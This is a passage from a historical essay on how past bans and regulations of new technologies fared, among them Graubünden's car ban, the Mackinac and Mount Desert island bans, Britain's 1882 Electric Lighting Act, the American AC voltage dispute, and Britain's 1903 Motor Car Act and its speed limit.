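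Farmers resented paying for roads that rich visitors used. Rosenfluh's *Als die Autos skifahren lernten* (2018) reprints a leaflet with the question of who would compensate them for the strip of dust on either side of the road. Carriers feared for their livelihoods. The historian Simon Bundi says the canton had also recently spent heavily on the Rhaetian Railway, which regarded cars as competition for goods traffic (Steiner, 2025, *Graubünden’s hairpin turn from car-free to four-wheel drive*). Many resorts favoured the ban at first too, Landwehr says, because their guests wanted to get away from city traffic.

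The cantonal parliament was less hostile to cars than the voters were. In 1906 it opened some roads to drivers who paid a 50-franc fee, but voters overturned the decision on 13 October 1907. In 1910 it opened only the short stretch from the cantonal border to Chur, the capital. Opponents responded with a popular initiative, a law proposed by citizens and put to a vote, which passed on 5 March 1911. It banned all cars and motorcycles and took away the government's power to grant permits.

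The ban became a much greater burden during the First World War, because horses were scarce and the canton still had to move food and fuel. In 1918 the Swiss federal government used emergency powers to let the canton license vehicles for essential supplies, and later for medical purposes. The canton licensed 22 vehicles. But in March 1920 voters rejected a proposal to lift part of the ban permanently, by 14,644 to 6,754, and the government announced that the wartime permits would end that June.

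A group that included permit holders challenged the ban in court and lost. They argued that no other canton or civilised country still shut cars out completely. The Federal Supreme Court said it had to decide only whether serious public reasons supported the ban, not whether the ban was necessary. It found that dust, fumes and danger to other road users were sufficient reasons, especially in a mountain canton where the law did not yet hold drivers to a stricter standard of liability. It left the canton to weigh the ban's advantages and disadvantages.

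But by then some residents were travelling by motor vehicle every day. The federal post office was not subject to the cantonal ban and started a bus service from Reichenau to Flims on 15 June 1919 (Zwischengas' *Das Jahrhundert des Automobils*). Landwehr says the service cut the journey by two hours and 50 minutes. The resorts were also beginning to worry about losing visitors to places that admitted cars.

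In May 1921 Swiss voters approved a constitutional article that let cantons go on banning cars but allowed the federal government to open roads needed for through traffic (Bolliger 2010, *Regelung des Strassen- und Luftverkehrs als erdauerte neue Bundeskompetenzen*). A motoring paper of the time argued that the federal government was now obliged to override Graubünden's ban, and complained about the list of roads the canton had offered to open (Zwischengas, *Zur Freigabe der Graubündner Durchgangsstrassen*).

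Swissinfo's *The Swiss canton where cars had to be pulled by horses* wrongly repeats a popular story that voters refused nine times before giving in at the tenth vote. They approved a trial opening of some roads on 24 June 1923, under a law with an expiry clause. Press reports in the archive of the classic-car site Zwischengas show that this law lapsed on 31 December 1924 and that the 1911 ban then applied again. The cantonal government confirmed the ban's return after another vote on 18 January 1925.

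Five months later, on 21 June 1925, 52% of voters lifted the ban, according to Swissinfo's *The Swiss canton where cars had to be pulled by horses*. Some people suspected that the government had chosen a date when many farmers would be in the mountain pastures and unable to vote. The canton still banned coaches for more than eight people until 1927, and continued to ban lorries from valleys with a railway.

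### Two resort islands

Mount Desert Island in Maine and Mackinac Island both attracted summer visitors who liked quiet roads and horse-drawn carriages. Both banned cars, but only Mackinac's ban survived.

On Mount Desert, wealthy summer residents were prominent supporters of the ban. Charles W. Eliot, for many years the president of Harvard, signed a public letter defending it (Curtis, Eliot and colleagues, in *An Auto-less Summer Resort*). The town of Eden, which included Bar Harbor, voted on 1 July 1903 to close certain roads to cars, according to testimony in an early prosecution described by the local blog History Mount Desert Island (2020). In 1909 the state legislature passed a bill for a ban in all four of the island's towns (Maine State Legislature's *An Act to prohibit the use of automobiles* (1909)).

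Legislators soon began to undo the ban, limiting it in 1911 to two towns, Eden and Mount Desert (Maine State Legislature (1911)). Opponents did not want rich visitors to decide who used public roads. The Bar Harbor Historical Society's *The Car Wars of MDI* quotes an anonymous letter writer who said that the "aristocracy of Bar Harbor" deserved no special privilege.

A 1913 bill proposed a compromise. Its drafters accepted that summer visitors were Eden's main business and that cars would "seriously interfere" with it for most of the season. But they thought the interest of "the people of the state at large" required letting motorists drive to Bar Harbor at the start of summer (Maine State Legislature). The number of registered cars in Maine had grown from about 730 in 1905 to 10,676 in 1913 (Reilly, 2024).

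The legislature went further than a seasonal opening and repealed the ban for Eden that year, but it let the town's voters close certain roads if they put up signs (Maine State Legislature (1913)). It also repealed the 1909 ban for the town of Mount Desert (Maine State Legislature's *An Act Relating to the Use of Automobiles* (1913)). In April 1915 it removed Mount Desert's remaining power to ban cars west of Somes Sound, the inlet that nearly divides the island (Maine State Legislature's *An Act Relating to the Use of Automobiles* (1915)). In *From Horses to Horsepower*, Horner calls the whole dispute a ten-year war.

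On Mackinac, carriage operators petitioned the village council for a ban, saying that cars endangered their property, their customers and everyone else on the streets. The council passed one the same day, according to Mackinac State Historic Parks' *Celebrating 125 Years of Mackinac Island's Automobile Ban* (2023). By then, 6 July 1898, carriage tours had been running for more than three decades (Mackinac Island Tourism Bureau's *History of Cars on Mackinac Island*).

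The village ban did not cover the state park, which now makes up about 84% of the island (Smithsonian Magazine's *How America’s Forgotten Second National Park Lost Its Federal Status*). The park commission added its own ban in 1901 after a summer resident's steam car reportedly injured horses and caused carriages to crash. Some people have since tried to evade or repeal the rules, but the city and park still enforce them.

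The ban has always allowed some necessary uses of motor vehicles. The island has an ambulance and fire engines, and the authorities issue permits for construction vehicles and utility trucks, as Johnson explains. The main dispute today is over electric bicycles.

### Whether bans always fail

The table compares the six cases.

| Ban | Main supporters | Who bore the cost | Substitute | Pressure from outside traffic | Outcome |
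|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcastle and Carlisle, 1829 | Landowners | Railway company, passengers | Horses on the rails | Slight | Parliament lifted it in 1835 |
| Park Avenue, 1903 | State legislators, after a collision | Railways | Electric trains | Heavy, but trains could switch | Steam never returned |
| Prince Edward Island, 1908 | Rural horse owners | A few car owners | Horses, trains | Slight | Lifted in stages from 1913 |
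| Graubünden, 1900 | Farmers, carriers, at first resorts | Motorists, doctors, later resorts | Horses, trains, then post buses | Heavy | Voters lifted it in 1925 |
| Mount Desert Island, 1909 | Summer residents | Motorists, some residents | Horses | Growing | Lifted in stages from 1911 |
| Mackinac, 1898 | Carriage operators | Residents with goods or people to move | Horses, bicycles | Almost none | Still in force |

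Mackinac shows that bans do not always fail, and Park Avenue is a second example if a ban counts as successful when nobody wants the machine back. Even Graubünden's ban did what a majority of voters wanted for most of 25 years. We cannot use these six cases to estimate how often bans fail, though, because people tend to write about the strange or long-lasting ones.

A common explanation, that bans survive in small places that profit from them, fits only some cases. It fits Mackinac well. The island has about 600 residents and can host more than a million visitors a year, according to Go World Travel's *The Michigan Island That Banned Cars in 1898 and Never Looked Back*, and many of the visitors come partly for the horses. Mount Desert was also a small resort, and even the drafters of a bill to admit cars thought its main business benefited from keeping them out, yet its ban did not survive.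 In Graubünden, the resorts changed their minds about whether the ban was profitable. New York's ban survived in a large city, though its railways had a good substitute for the banned machines and could recover some of the cost.

Geography probably helps explain why Mackinac Island's car ban lasted and Mount Desert Island's did not. A bridge connects Mount Desert to the mainland, so the ban stopped motorists who could otherwise have driven straight to Bar Harbor. Nobody can drive to Mackinac or through it to somewhere else. Mackinac's village council and park commission also made their own rules, whereas Maine's legislature had to consider drivers from the whole state. Two islands are too few to show whether geography or the choice of rule-maker mattered more.

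Graubünden's car owners could not have won the vote by themselves, since the canton had only 136 registered cars at the end of 1925, six months later. Far more people had ridden in a post bus and seen what a motor vehicle could do.

The post bus also shows how an exemption can weaken a ban. It carried ordinary passengers on journeys that the ban had reserved for horses and trains, and it was much faster. Mackinac's exemptions mostly cover work that horses do badly, such as fighting fires and moving heavy materials. They remove some of the strongest reasons to repeal the ban without giving visitors a motorised alternative to the carriage.

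The quality of the substitute therefore seems to matter more than the size of the place. Horses became a worse substitute for locomotives as engines improved, and for lorries when war made horses scarce. Electric trains were better than steam trains in a tunnel from the start. On Mackinac, a slow carriage ride is part of what visitors pay for, so faster cars do not make it less attractive. Any proposed ban, including a pause or ban on advanced AI, raises the same questions about what people would use instead and whether it would still be good enough ten years later.

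## Ownership terms, voltage limits and buried wires in early electricity supply

Britain's Electric Lighting Act of 1882 made private electricity suppliers subject to compulsory purchase, though Parliament never banned public supply. Hardly anyone used the Act, and Parliament relaxed its terms in 1888. In the United States, Thomas Edison's company and its allies failed to persuade legislatures to limit the voltage of a rival system. Two other American responses to electrical danger lasted much longer. New York made companies bury their wires, and fire insurers helped to write a wiring code that is still in use.

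### What the 1882 Act allowed

A company that wanted to supply a whole district had to dig up streets to lay cables, and it risked prosecution for creating a nuisance if it did so without powers from Parliament. Lord Sudeley, who introduced the government's bill in the Lords, said getting a private Act could cost £10,000 or £20,000, according to Hansard.

The 1882 Act offered two cheaper routes. The Board of Trade could grant a licence for up to seven years if the local authority consented. It could also grant a provisional order, which needed no local consent but took effect only when Parliament confirmed it. Local authorities could apply too, and could borrow against local taxes to pay for the works. Everyone who held a licence or order had to obey the Board's rules on safety and regular supply.

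A company with a provisional order also had to accept the purchase right. *The State and Electrical Distribution*, a hostile essay by Gordon, who had worked in the industry since it began, traces how the terms changed. The bill of April 1882 allowed purchase after seven years and every five years after that. A Commons committee changed the seven years to 15, and the Lords then settled on 21, with later chances every seven. In 1886 the physicist Lord Rayleigh gave the committee's figure as 14, but the Lords amendment in Hansard replaces the words "fifteen years".

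Joseph Chamberlain, the President of the Board of Trade, had supported 15 years as a compromise between the government and the companies, but he changed his mind within months. The committee had expected small experiments, such as lighting one street, but by August he thought some companies would spend hundreds of thousands of pounds. Sir John Jenkins objected that every company except Edison's had accepted 15 years. Sir John Lubbock disagreed, saying that the chairmen of the Hammond and Swan companies had both protested.

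Ministers wanted to avoid repeating what had happened with gas and water, where private companies had gained local monopolies that towns could buy out only at great expense. They pointed out that the bill set no limit on an electricity company's profits during its term.

### Why the price formula worried investors

Section 27 of the Act set the price at the current market value of the company's land, buildings and equipment, with nothing added for goodwill, profits or the forced sale. A town could decline to buy, and normally would unless the business was worth more than these assets. The owners could therefore expect to end up with the lower of the two values.

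Suppose a company spends £100,000 on its works, which are worth £30,000 second-hand when the purchase date arrives. The town can then take the business for £30,000 if it is worth £150,000, or leave it with the owners if it is worth only £10,000. To get their money back if the town buys, the owners must already have recovered £70,000 from customers on top of running costs. Ignoring interest, that is £10,000 a year over seven years, about £4,700 over 15 or about £3,300 over 21. A longer term therefore helped investors even if the formula stayed the same, but it did not let them keep the value of a successful business.

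An article in The Times, which Gordon quotes, pointed out that a company would have to recover this money through higher prices while competing with gas, which was already cheaper. Hansard records that Rayleigh raised another problem in the Lords in 1886. A supply company would start small and raise more capital as it grew, but someone who bought new shares in its fifteenth year would have only six years to earn the money back. The company would therefore struggle to expand or modernise long before the town could buy it.

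The Act's supporters had some good answers. The Earl of Camperdown said companies that disliked the terms did not have to accept them. The Lord Chancellor told the Lords that one company was ready to make 95 applications. Tramway companies had also raised money under a similar 21-year purchase rule since 1870. Gordon thought trams were a poor comparison, because a tram company could expect passengers at once and had its street to itself. The tramway law also stopped a council from running trams for profit, so a company that had to sell its track could hope to rent it back.

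### Unused powers and the change of 1888

In February 1888 an MP asked how many of the powers granted under the Act were in use. Sir Michael Hicks-Beach, then President of the Board of Trade, replied that companies had received 59 provisional orders and five licences, and local authorities 15 orders and two licences. According to Hansard, the Board was "not aware of any cases" in which anyone was using these powers. He declined to give a reason in a short answer.

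Parliament had already considered changing the law in 1886, when a Lords committee examined three bills. Rayleigh's bill would have treated electricity companies like gas companies. Towns could not force gas companies to sell, but the companies could raise their dividends only if they cut their prices. Hansard records that Viscount Bury wanted to keep the purchase right but delay it for 42 years, and Gordon adds that towns would have had to pay for a going concern. The government proposed a delay of about 30 years and no change to the price formula. Lubbock and other financiers told the committee that a longer term alone would not attract capital. The towns wanted to keep both the purchase right and the price formula.

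Lord Thurlow introduced another bill in 1888. According to Hansard, he said that the United States had 120 electric light companies paying dividends of 6 to 14 per cent, while the industry in England was almost at a standstill. He offered to drop a clause on goodwill because it had met opposition. Lord Salisbury, who had criticised the original purchase terms in 1882 and was now Prime Minister, said that bad bargains with gas and water companies had made some caution reasonable, but that Parliament might have been too cautious.

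The 1888 Act extended the first period to 42 years and the later intervals to ten. It still excluded goodwill from the price, but a valuer now had to consider that the equipment was ready for immediate use. In the example above, the owners would need to recover about £1,700 a year instead of £3,300.

The same Act made one rule stricter by requiring the local authority's consent for a provisional order, unless the Board of Trade decided to do without it. In 1889 Sir George Campbell complained in the Commons that the Board had overridden local objections to some orders, according to Hansard. But Gordon says that in a later session the Board granted no order without written consent. At Barrow-in-Furness, the corporation, which owned the gasworks, opposed an electricity company, saying that nobody in the town wanted electric light. The company had canvassed the town and found enough customers,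 but the Board still refused the order.

### The boom and crash of 1882

Critics such as Gordon blamed the Act for the lost years between 1882 and 1888. Kennedy and Delargy (2025), in *The False Start*, tested this explanation by tracing how much money electrical companies raised on British stock exchanges and what their shareholders got back. They found that 39 ventures raised £2.2 million in cash in 1882 alone. Edison had raised only about £370,000 in the United States by the end of 1885.

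Their yearly totals show how abruptly the money stopped:

| Year | Raised by British electrical companies |
|---|---|
| 1880 | £518,000 |
| 1881 | £150,000 |
| 1882 | £2,157,000 |
| 1883 | £171,000 |
| 1884 | £192,000 |
| 1885 | £152,000 |
| 1886 | £91,000 |
| 1887 | £635,000 |
| 1888 | £745,000 |

Almost half of the money raised in 1882 went to Anglo-American Brush and 16 companies that had bought regional rights from it. Brush owned the rights to an American system of arc lighting, a very bright light suited to streets and large halls. In August 1882, the month the Act became law, its directors paid out the cash from selling the regional rights as a special dividend of 100 per cent, and gave themselves bonuses based on it. In December they demanded more money from shareholders to repay bank loans they had not disclosed.

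Share prices collapsed, and shares in the most important regional company, run by the engineer Robert Hammond, fell from £12 in June to £3 at the end of the year. By the end of 1885 all but one of the regional companies had gone into liquidation, and their shareholders had recovered less than a tenth of their cash. Hammond was a capable engineer with a good generator to sell, but he could not raise more money and closed his company that year. Customers had also become wary, asking for stronger guarantees and delaying payment until the equipment met them.

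Sir William Siemens died in November 1883, another loss for the industry. He had set up a public supply at Godalming and just completed an electric railway in Ireland. His brother Werner took control from Berlin and told the London firm to concentrate on undersea telegraph cables. Kennedy and Delargy argue that when large-scale supply began in Britain in 1888, the country had few manufacturers able to develop better equipment. The new supply companies assembled what they could, mainly to light the homes of wealthy people, and their electricity was expensive.

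### Companies that avoided the Act

Kennedy and Delargy agree that the Act discouraged investment, but they also found companies that succeeded by avoiding it. A local authority's powers under the Act depended on its control of the streets, so a company that ran its wires over roofs could reach customers without asking permission.

Arthur Holmes and John Vaudrey, two consulting engineers, did this in Liverpool. They founded a company in January 1883 with a nominal capital of £10,000 and supplied hotels, theatres, restaurants and houses from a station in the city centre. The company paid its first dividend in 1885 and doubled its capital in 1887, before Parliament changed the law. It sought official permission only in 1888, when it wanted to put cables under the streets.

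The Board of Trade attached a purchase right to that permission, but on better terms for the company than the Act's, because Liverpool Corporation would have to pay for a going concern. The corporation grew impatient as the company prospered, and in 1896 it paid £405,000 for shares with a face value of £250,000. Shareholders had earned the equivalent of 9.3 per cent a year on everything they had invested.

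In Brighton, a private company supplied electricity without permission, while the corporation had permission but refused to use it. When the Board of Trade threatened to revoke that permission, the corporation set up a rival supply. The two competed expensively for more than three years before the company agreed to sell in 1894. The company's shareholders earned only 2.7 per cent a year.

Kennedy and Delargy identified 17 companies that local authorities bought before 1914. Only one of the sales, at Winchester, was compulsory. The average return, weighted by investment size, was about 11 per cent a year, even with three failed companies counted as zero. They concluded that investors' fears of compulsory purchase were "badly misguided".

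That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. Twelve of the 17 companies started after Parliament had extended the term to 42 years, so their returns are weak evidence about the 21-year rule. Nearly all the sales were by agreement, so they did not test the statutory price formula. The sample also leaves out any companies that were never founded because investors disliked the terms.

### How much of the delay the Act explains

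The crash makes it hard to believe that the Act alone held Britain back. Investors knew about the purchase clause well before they stopped buying shares. The Commons committee settled on 15 years in late May 1882, and Hammond's shares peaked in June. Buyers may not have read the bill carefully, but its terms did not prevent the boom.

The local authorities' unused orders also suggest that the purchase clause alone did not hold back electricity supply. Nobody could force a town to sell its electricity works at second-hand prices, but towns did no more than companies. Gordon argues that they were waiting for private investors to take the risks. Many also owned gasworks that electricity might have harmed. A more generous purchase clause would not have removed these reasons.

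On the other hand, investment revived about when one would expect if the Act mattered. Money returned in 1887, when investors expected Parliament to change the law. Kennedy and Delargy accept that many of the companies that issued shares after the change had been waiting for it. Gordon reports expert evidence from 1886 that almost every large town in America and on the Continent had a central station. He named only three in Britain, although he missed Liverpool's. He thought investors would have recovered from the crash fairly quickly if the law had offered them a reasonable return.

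Britain had a crash and a restrictive law at the same time, so comparing it with other countries cannot separate their effects. The two probably harmed different parts of the industry. The Act mainly held back companies that needed to lay cables under streets. It did not let towns buy factories that made lamps or generators, so the crash and Siemens's death probably did more to weaken the manufacturers. One manufacturer, Edison and Swan United, raised £44,600 fairly easily after the crash. It had a good reputation and mostly sold lamps, a business that did not depend on the Act.

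Kennedy and Delargy also think critics have paid too much attention to the 21-year term and too little to the assumption that local authorities should control supply. Extending the term in 1888 did not change that assumption, and the new consent rule strengthened it.

### The American campaign to limit voltage

The American dispute was over whether to transmit electricity as direct or alternating current. Edison's system used direct current at about 110 volts and could supply only customers less than a mile from the power station. George Westinghouse and others used alternating current, which transformers can raise to a high voltage for transmission and lower again for use in buildings.

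Supplying electricity at a higher voltage requires less copper. The current in a wire equals the power delivered divided by the voltage, and the heat lost rises with the square of the current. Delivering the same power at 300 volts instead of 1,000 therefore takes 3.3 times the current and wastes about 11 times as much energy in the same wire. A company could avoid the extra loss by using 11 times as much copper, but that would make long lines far too expensive.

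By the end of 1887, Westinghouse had 68 alternating-current power stations and Edison had 121 using direct current. Edison's salesmen were losing contracts to cheaper systems. In the spring of 1888, several people in New York died after touching wires connected to high-voltage arc lighting. Harold Brown, a largely self-taught electrical engineer, blamed alternating current in a letter to a newspaper that June. He then asked the city's Board of Electrical Control to limit it to 300 volts.

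Edison lent Brown equipment, an assistant and space in his laboratory. On 30 July, Brown gave a public demonstration at Columbia College in which a dog survived shocks of up to 1,000 volts of direct current and then died from 330 volts of alternating current. Critics replied that the earlier shocks had weakened the dog, so four days later Brown killed three more using only alternating current. In December he killed four calves and a horse at Edison's laboratory. Alternating current at mains frequencies is more dangerous than direct current at the same voltage, but Brown's experiments did not show that limiting the voltage was the only remedy.

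Edison's motives were mixed. He had a business to protect, but he had also predicted in a private letter of 1886 that Westinghouse would kill a customer within six months of installing a large system. Brown denied that Edison's company was behind him. In August 1889 the New York Sun published letters stolen from Brown's office. They showed that the company had given him $5,000 to buy Westinghouse generators for the state's new electric chair. It had also paid to send his pamphlets to legislators in Missouri.

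New York did not adopt the 300-volt limit. Bills to restrict voltage came close to passing in Ohio and Virginia, but failed there too.

### John Feeks and New York's wires

In March 1888 a peer told the House of Lords that electricity companies in New York had to put their cables underground, according to Hansard. A New York State Act of 1884 did require companies in the state's largest cities to bury their wires by November 1885, but most had not complied. Lighting wires carrying up to 6,000 volts still hung among telephone, telegraph and fire alarm lines. Defunct companies had abandoned about a third of all the wires, and the insulation on many others was rotting.

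A blizzard brought down many of the lines that month and increased support for burying them. But Western Union, the telegraph company, obtained an injunction, and one of the lighting companies told the courts that its lines were perfectly safe.

On 11 October 1889 John Feeks, a Western Union lineman, climbed a pole in lower Manhattan to work on telegraph wires that should have carried only a weak current. One of them had touched a high-voltage lighting line elsewhere. The shock killed him in front of a lunchtime crowd, and his body hung in the burning tangle of wires for most of an hour.

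Mayor Hugh Grant ordered the removal of dangerous wires. The lighting companies won an injunction to stop him, but a higher court lifted it in December, and city workers began cutting down wires and poles. Edison, who still wanted a limit on voltage, had argued in a magazine article in November that burying high-voltage lines would only move the danger into manholes and houses. The city instead enforced burial, the legislature's remedy from five years earlier, and the companies gradually moved their lines into underground conduits.

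### Why burial and wiring standards outlasted the voltage campaign

A 300-volt limit would have removed the main advantage of alternating current, and with it the cheapest way to supply smaller towns and the outer parts of large ones. Burying cables was expensive, but a company could still use any voltage if the insulation was good enough. Burial also dealt more directly with the accidents in the street. Feeks died because wires belonging to different companies could touch, and limiting the voltage of alternating current would not have kept them apart.

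Legislators also had good reason to distrust the limit's main supporters, who were trying to use the law against a commercial rival. Their support did not last. Financiers took control of policy at Edison's company, its subsidiaries began adding alternating current, and in 1892 it merged with Thomson-Houston, a large maker of alternating-current equipment, to form General Electric. After that, no major manufacturer had much to gain from a low limit.

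Burial rules had wider support. Chicago and most European cities already required companies to bury high-voltage lines, so New York's companies could not plausibly claim that burial was impossible. Once a company had paid for underground conduits, it had little reason to campaign for the right to put wires back on poles. The rules lasted best in densely populated areas. Burying wires cost much more per customer in thinly populated places, where American utilities still widely use overhead lines.

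Insurance companies had to pay for fires caused by bad wiring, so they began setting conditions for the buildings they insured. By the mid-1890s, Americans were using five wiring codes, which complicated work for manufacturers and electricians who operated in more than one city. Insurers, engineers, architects and manufacturers met in 1896 to reconcile the codes, and the first National Electrical Code appeared in 1897.

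Insurers also paid for testing. William Merrill, an engineer who had inspected the electrical installations at the Chicago world's fair of 1893, opened a small laboratory in Chicago the following year. It became Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical products and lists those that meet its standards. Insurers could then check whether a switch was listed instead of judging it themselves.

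The code began as a private document and became law only where a state or city adopted it. The National Fire Protection Association took it over in 1911 and now revises it every three years, so legislators do not need to write technical rules. If a state law had set a limit of 300 volts, legislators would have had to pass another Act as soon as engineers learned to insulate cables better, whereas the association could change a requirement for a wire or fuse at the next revision. Manufacturers and electricians also gained a reason to keep the code because they had learned to work to it.

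### What became of the British rules

The British purchase right lasted for decades, but in London it never worked as Parliament had intended. The Board of Trade wanted local authorities to be able to buy all the London companies on the same date, so it counted the 42 years from 22 August 1889 for every company, as Hansard records. A company that started in 1895 would have had only about 36 years before it could be bought. In 1925 Parliament passed laws that moved the London purchase date from 1931 to 1971.

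The national government nationalised the industry before then, in 1948, taking over local authorities' electricity works as well as private companies. The nationalisation Act repealed the purchase clauses, and Parliament did not restore the towns' right to buy when it privatised electricity supply under an Act of 1989. The purchase right therefore has no recognisable successor, although the policy behind it, public ownership of supply, went much further than originally planned.

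The 1882 Act's effects on the structure of the industry lasted after the Act fell out of use. Bloomfield, in *British Electricity History*, writes that it "cast a long shadow" by entrenching small systems run by separate companies and towns. Britain had 666 electricity undertakings in 1931 and still had about 560 at nationalisation. In West Yorkshire in 1904, 16 systems followed local government boundaries. Some used direct current and others used alternating current at different frequencies, so they could not easily connect to each other. A large power station that opened nearby that December could generate electricity more cheaply, but most of the existing operators resisted buying from it until the First World War. The Act was not solely responsible, because early direct-current stations could serve only a small area anyway, but it gave towns a reason to defend those areas after the technical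 limit had gone.

The safety rules lasted longer. Section 4 of the 1888 Act, which restricted where companies could put electric lines, was still law almost a century later, when the *Telecommunications Act 1984* updated its references to telegraphs to cover modern telecommunications equipment. Parliament repealed the section in 1989, but the government kept the power, first given to the Board of Trade in 1882, to make safety regulations for electricity supply. Regulations made in 2002 now cover matters such as the depth of buried cables and the height of overhead lines.

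Britain also had an equivalent of the American wiring code. In 1882 a society of telegraph engineers published rules for preventing fires caused by electric lighting. Engineers have revised the rules many times since, and British electricians still follow the latest version.

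## Registration, driver licences, insurance and the return of the speed limit

The 1896 exemption meant that motor cars no longer needed an attendant on foot, but it left the police with no easy way to trace a driver who did not stop. Parliament addressed this in the Motor Car Act of 1903, which introduced number plates and driving licences and raised the speed limit to 20 miles an hour. In 1930 Parliament abolished the limit for ordinary cars and made insurance compulsory, and in 1934 it brought back a limit for built-up areas. Number plates, driving licences and insurance were all still required after the 1934 change.

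### What the 1903 Act required

Under the UK's *Motor Car Act 1903*, an owner had to register each car with a county or county borough council and display the number the council assigned. If a reckless driver refused to give a name, the owner had to tell the police anything that might identify the driver. Drivers also had to stop after an accident and, if asked, give their details and the car's number.

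Registration cost £1, or five shillings for a motor cycle. An MP had put the price of a car at £250 in 1896, so the fee added about 0.4 per cent to that price. Makers and dealers paid at most £3 a year for a general number that they could use on all the cars they had out on trial.

A driving licence cost five shillings a year and involved no test. The council had to grant one to any resident aged 17 or over (14 for a motor cycle) who was not disqualified. According to Hansard (1903), a peer proposed during the Lords debate that councils be allowed to refuse people with "no practical knowledge" of driving, but the government had already rejected a similar idea. The licence was useful mainly because a court could take it away, although it could not suspend a licence for a first or second offence of simply exceeding the speed limit.

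The Act controlled speed through a general offence and a fixed limit. The offence was to drive recklessly, negligently or at a speed dangerous to the public, and courts had to consider the road and the traffic on it. Section 9 also set the fixed limit of 20 miles an hour. Solicitors Journal's *Hold your horses* gives the maximum fines as £10 for a first offence, £20 for a second and £50 after that, and notes that a court could not convict on one witness's opinion of the speed. Parliament argued for the next thirty years about whether to rely on the general offence or the fixed limit.

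### The first American state laws

American states tried similar rules. In 1894 Vermont required someone to walk ahead of steam vehicles on its roads. Most accounts say it repealed the rule two years later. Connecticut set a statewide speed limit for motor vehicles in 1901, at 12 miles an hour in cities and 15 elsewhere. New York began registering cars the same year, for a fee of one dollar. It did not issue plates at first, so owners displayed their own initials on the back of the car.

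A popular but much more doubtful story says that Pennsylvania legislators voted unanimously in 1896 to make any driver who met livestock take the car apart and hide the pieces in the bushes, and that the governor vetoed the bill. The date is probably wrong, because the legislature held regular sessions only in odd-numbered years at the time. A very similar demand appears in a list of rules attributed to a farmers' anti-automobile society in the state, but that list had no legal force and may well have been a joke. Without a bill number or a veto message, the story should not count as evidence of how states regulated cars.

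### How a three-year law became permanent

Parliament set the 1903 Act to expire after three years. In 1905 the Home Secretary, Aretas Akers-Douglas, reminded MPs that it would come up for "renewal or review" in the next session (Hansard 1905). Parliament then renewed it repeatedly with very little review.

Each year the government put a long list of temporary Acts into a single bill, which extended them all. The Irish Free State inherited the practice, and its *Expiring Laws Continuance Act, 1922* used the standard wording, that the listed Acts would run to the end of the following year and "then expire unless further continued" (Irish Statute Book (1922)). When an MP asked in 1908 whether the Commons could discuss the Motor Car Act's inclusion, the Prime Minister, H. H. Asquith, replied that he understood members could not debate the merits of particular Acts at the bill's second reading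 (Hansard (1908)).

At the later committee stage, MPs could propose leaving an Act off the list, but they could not amend the Act itself. An MP who disliked the 20 mph limit would therefore have had to propose ending number plates and driving licences as well.

Some laws stayed on the list for much longer. Hansard's *Expiring Laws Continuance Bill* records a complaint by an MP, Everett, that Parliament had been renewing for 67 years a one-year Act of 1840 on local taxation. He thought the Act so unjust that no government had dared to make it permanent. Another member replied that nobody could reform the whole system of local taxation by dropping one statute, and Everett withdrew his motion.

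In 1922 a select committee criticised Parliament for continuing "temporary and experimental legislation" from year to year without suitable amendment or proper discussion (Hansard, 1922). The government then introduced a bill to make several of these Acts permanent, including the Motor Car Act. Viscount Curzon, a keen motorist, objected that the Ministry of Transport considered the Act out of date and was planning to replace it. The Commons approved the clause on permanent Acts the next day (Hansard, 1922). Yearly renewal of the Motor Car Act therefore ended in 1922, eight years before Parliament replaced the Act.

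Irish legislators debated the value of such renewals in 1924, when their government also wanted to make the Act permanent. One deputy, Cooper, said that the Commons had passed it after a week's debate in August 1903, knowing little about cars, and that yearly renewal would let reformers keep pressing for a new law. Another deputy called renewal "a perpetual stimulus". The minister replied that it probably delayed reform, because a government could admit that a law was poor and still leave it alone for another year. He added that deputies had no real choice, since they could not let the only law on motor traffic lapse. But he gave way, and the Act stayed temporary. The same list of laws to be made permanent included the Locomotives Act of 1865, the original red flag Act, and nobody objected to its inclusion (Oireachtas, *Dáil Éireann debate*, 1924).

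The British experience mostly supports the minister. In about sixteen years of renewals, Parliament never changed the 20 mph limit. But making the Act permanent did not bring reform quickly either. In 1930 the Minister of Transport, Herbert Morrison, said temporary measures became permanent because Parliament lacked time. An expiry clause sets a date for a decision, but legislators also need a replacement to vote for and time to debate the law.

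### A speed limit that nobody kept

Britain had 13,240 cars in 1904, when the 1903 Act took effect (Grace's Guide, *1904-7 Automobile Statistics*). By 1930 it had 2,287,326 motor vehicles of all kinds (Hansard, 1939), many of them capable of far more than 20 miles an hour.

Morrison's Road Traffic Bill, which closely followed the advice of a Royal Commission, abolished the speed limit for ordinary cars. He told the Commons that probably not one member of either House observed it, and that legislators had no right to enforce limits they did not intend to keep themselves. The police had to tolerate offences they saw every day. If they had enforced the limit on everyone, he said, congestion would have been much worse (Hansard (1930)).

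Some MPs wanted a higher limit instead. Alfred Salter, a doctor and Labour MP, proposed 35 miles an hour in an amendment supported by the London County Council and groups representing pedestrians and cyclists. According to Hansard, Morrison opposed it because he thought drivers would treat 35 as a normal speed to aim for. He said even five miles an hour could be dangerous on the wrong side of a corner, and he wanted drivers to judge their speed by the circumstances.

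To make up for the loss of the speed limit, Morrison proposed up to four months in prison or a £50 fine for a first conviction for dangerous driving, and heavier penalties for repeat offenders. The bill also created a lesser offence of careless driving. Commercial Motor had welcomed this offence in an earlier draft bill as a way to deal with minor cases once the limit had gone. Morrison also promised money for police cars and motor cycles, and an official code of good conduct for all road users. Breaking the code would not be an offence in itself, but courts could treat it as evidence.

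Salter replied that the police usually prosecuted dangerous drivers only after they had hit somebody. He thought it inconsistent to keep speed limits for heavy vehicles. He said that between 1920 and 1926 the number of light cars and motor cycles on London's streets had risen by 65 per cent, while the number of people they killed had risen by 112 per cent. When another member asked how many of these accidents excessive speed had caused, Salter said he was not arguing that point. Morrison defended the limits because heavy vehicles did more damage in a collision and were harder to control. Another MP added that the authorities could check a bus company's timetable to see whether its drivers had to speed.

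Morrison's point about a discredited law was a good argument against a limit of 20 miles an hour, but a weak one against 35. Salter's seconder, Naylor, said that drivers broke the existing limit because it was too low, and that Parliament should set one high enough to enforce. Morrison's only real answer was that a higher limit would encourage people to drive up to it, and he had no figures for how many would. The Commons rejected the amendment by 180 votes to 99 on a free vote.

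Some older kinds of rule survived. Morrison's bill required at least two people to drive or attend a heavy locomotive, and another for each trailer after the first. Trade unions had long asked for extra attendants. The bill also gave him the power to change the weight limits for each class of vehicle by regulation, because he expected the classes in the bill to "become nonsense in a few years" if the technology changed.

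### Compulsory insurance

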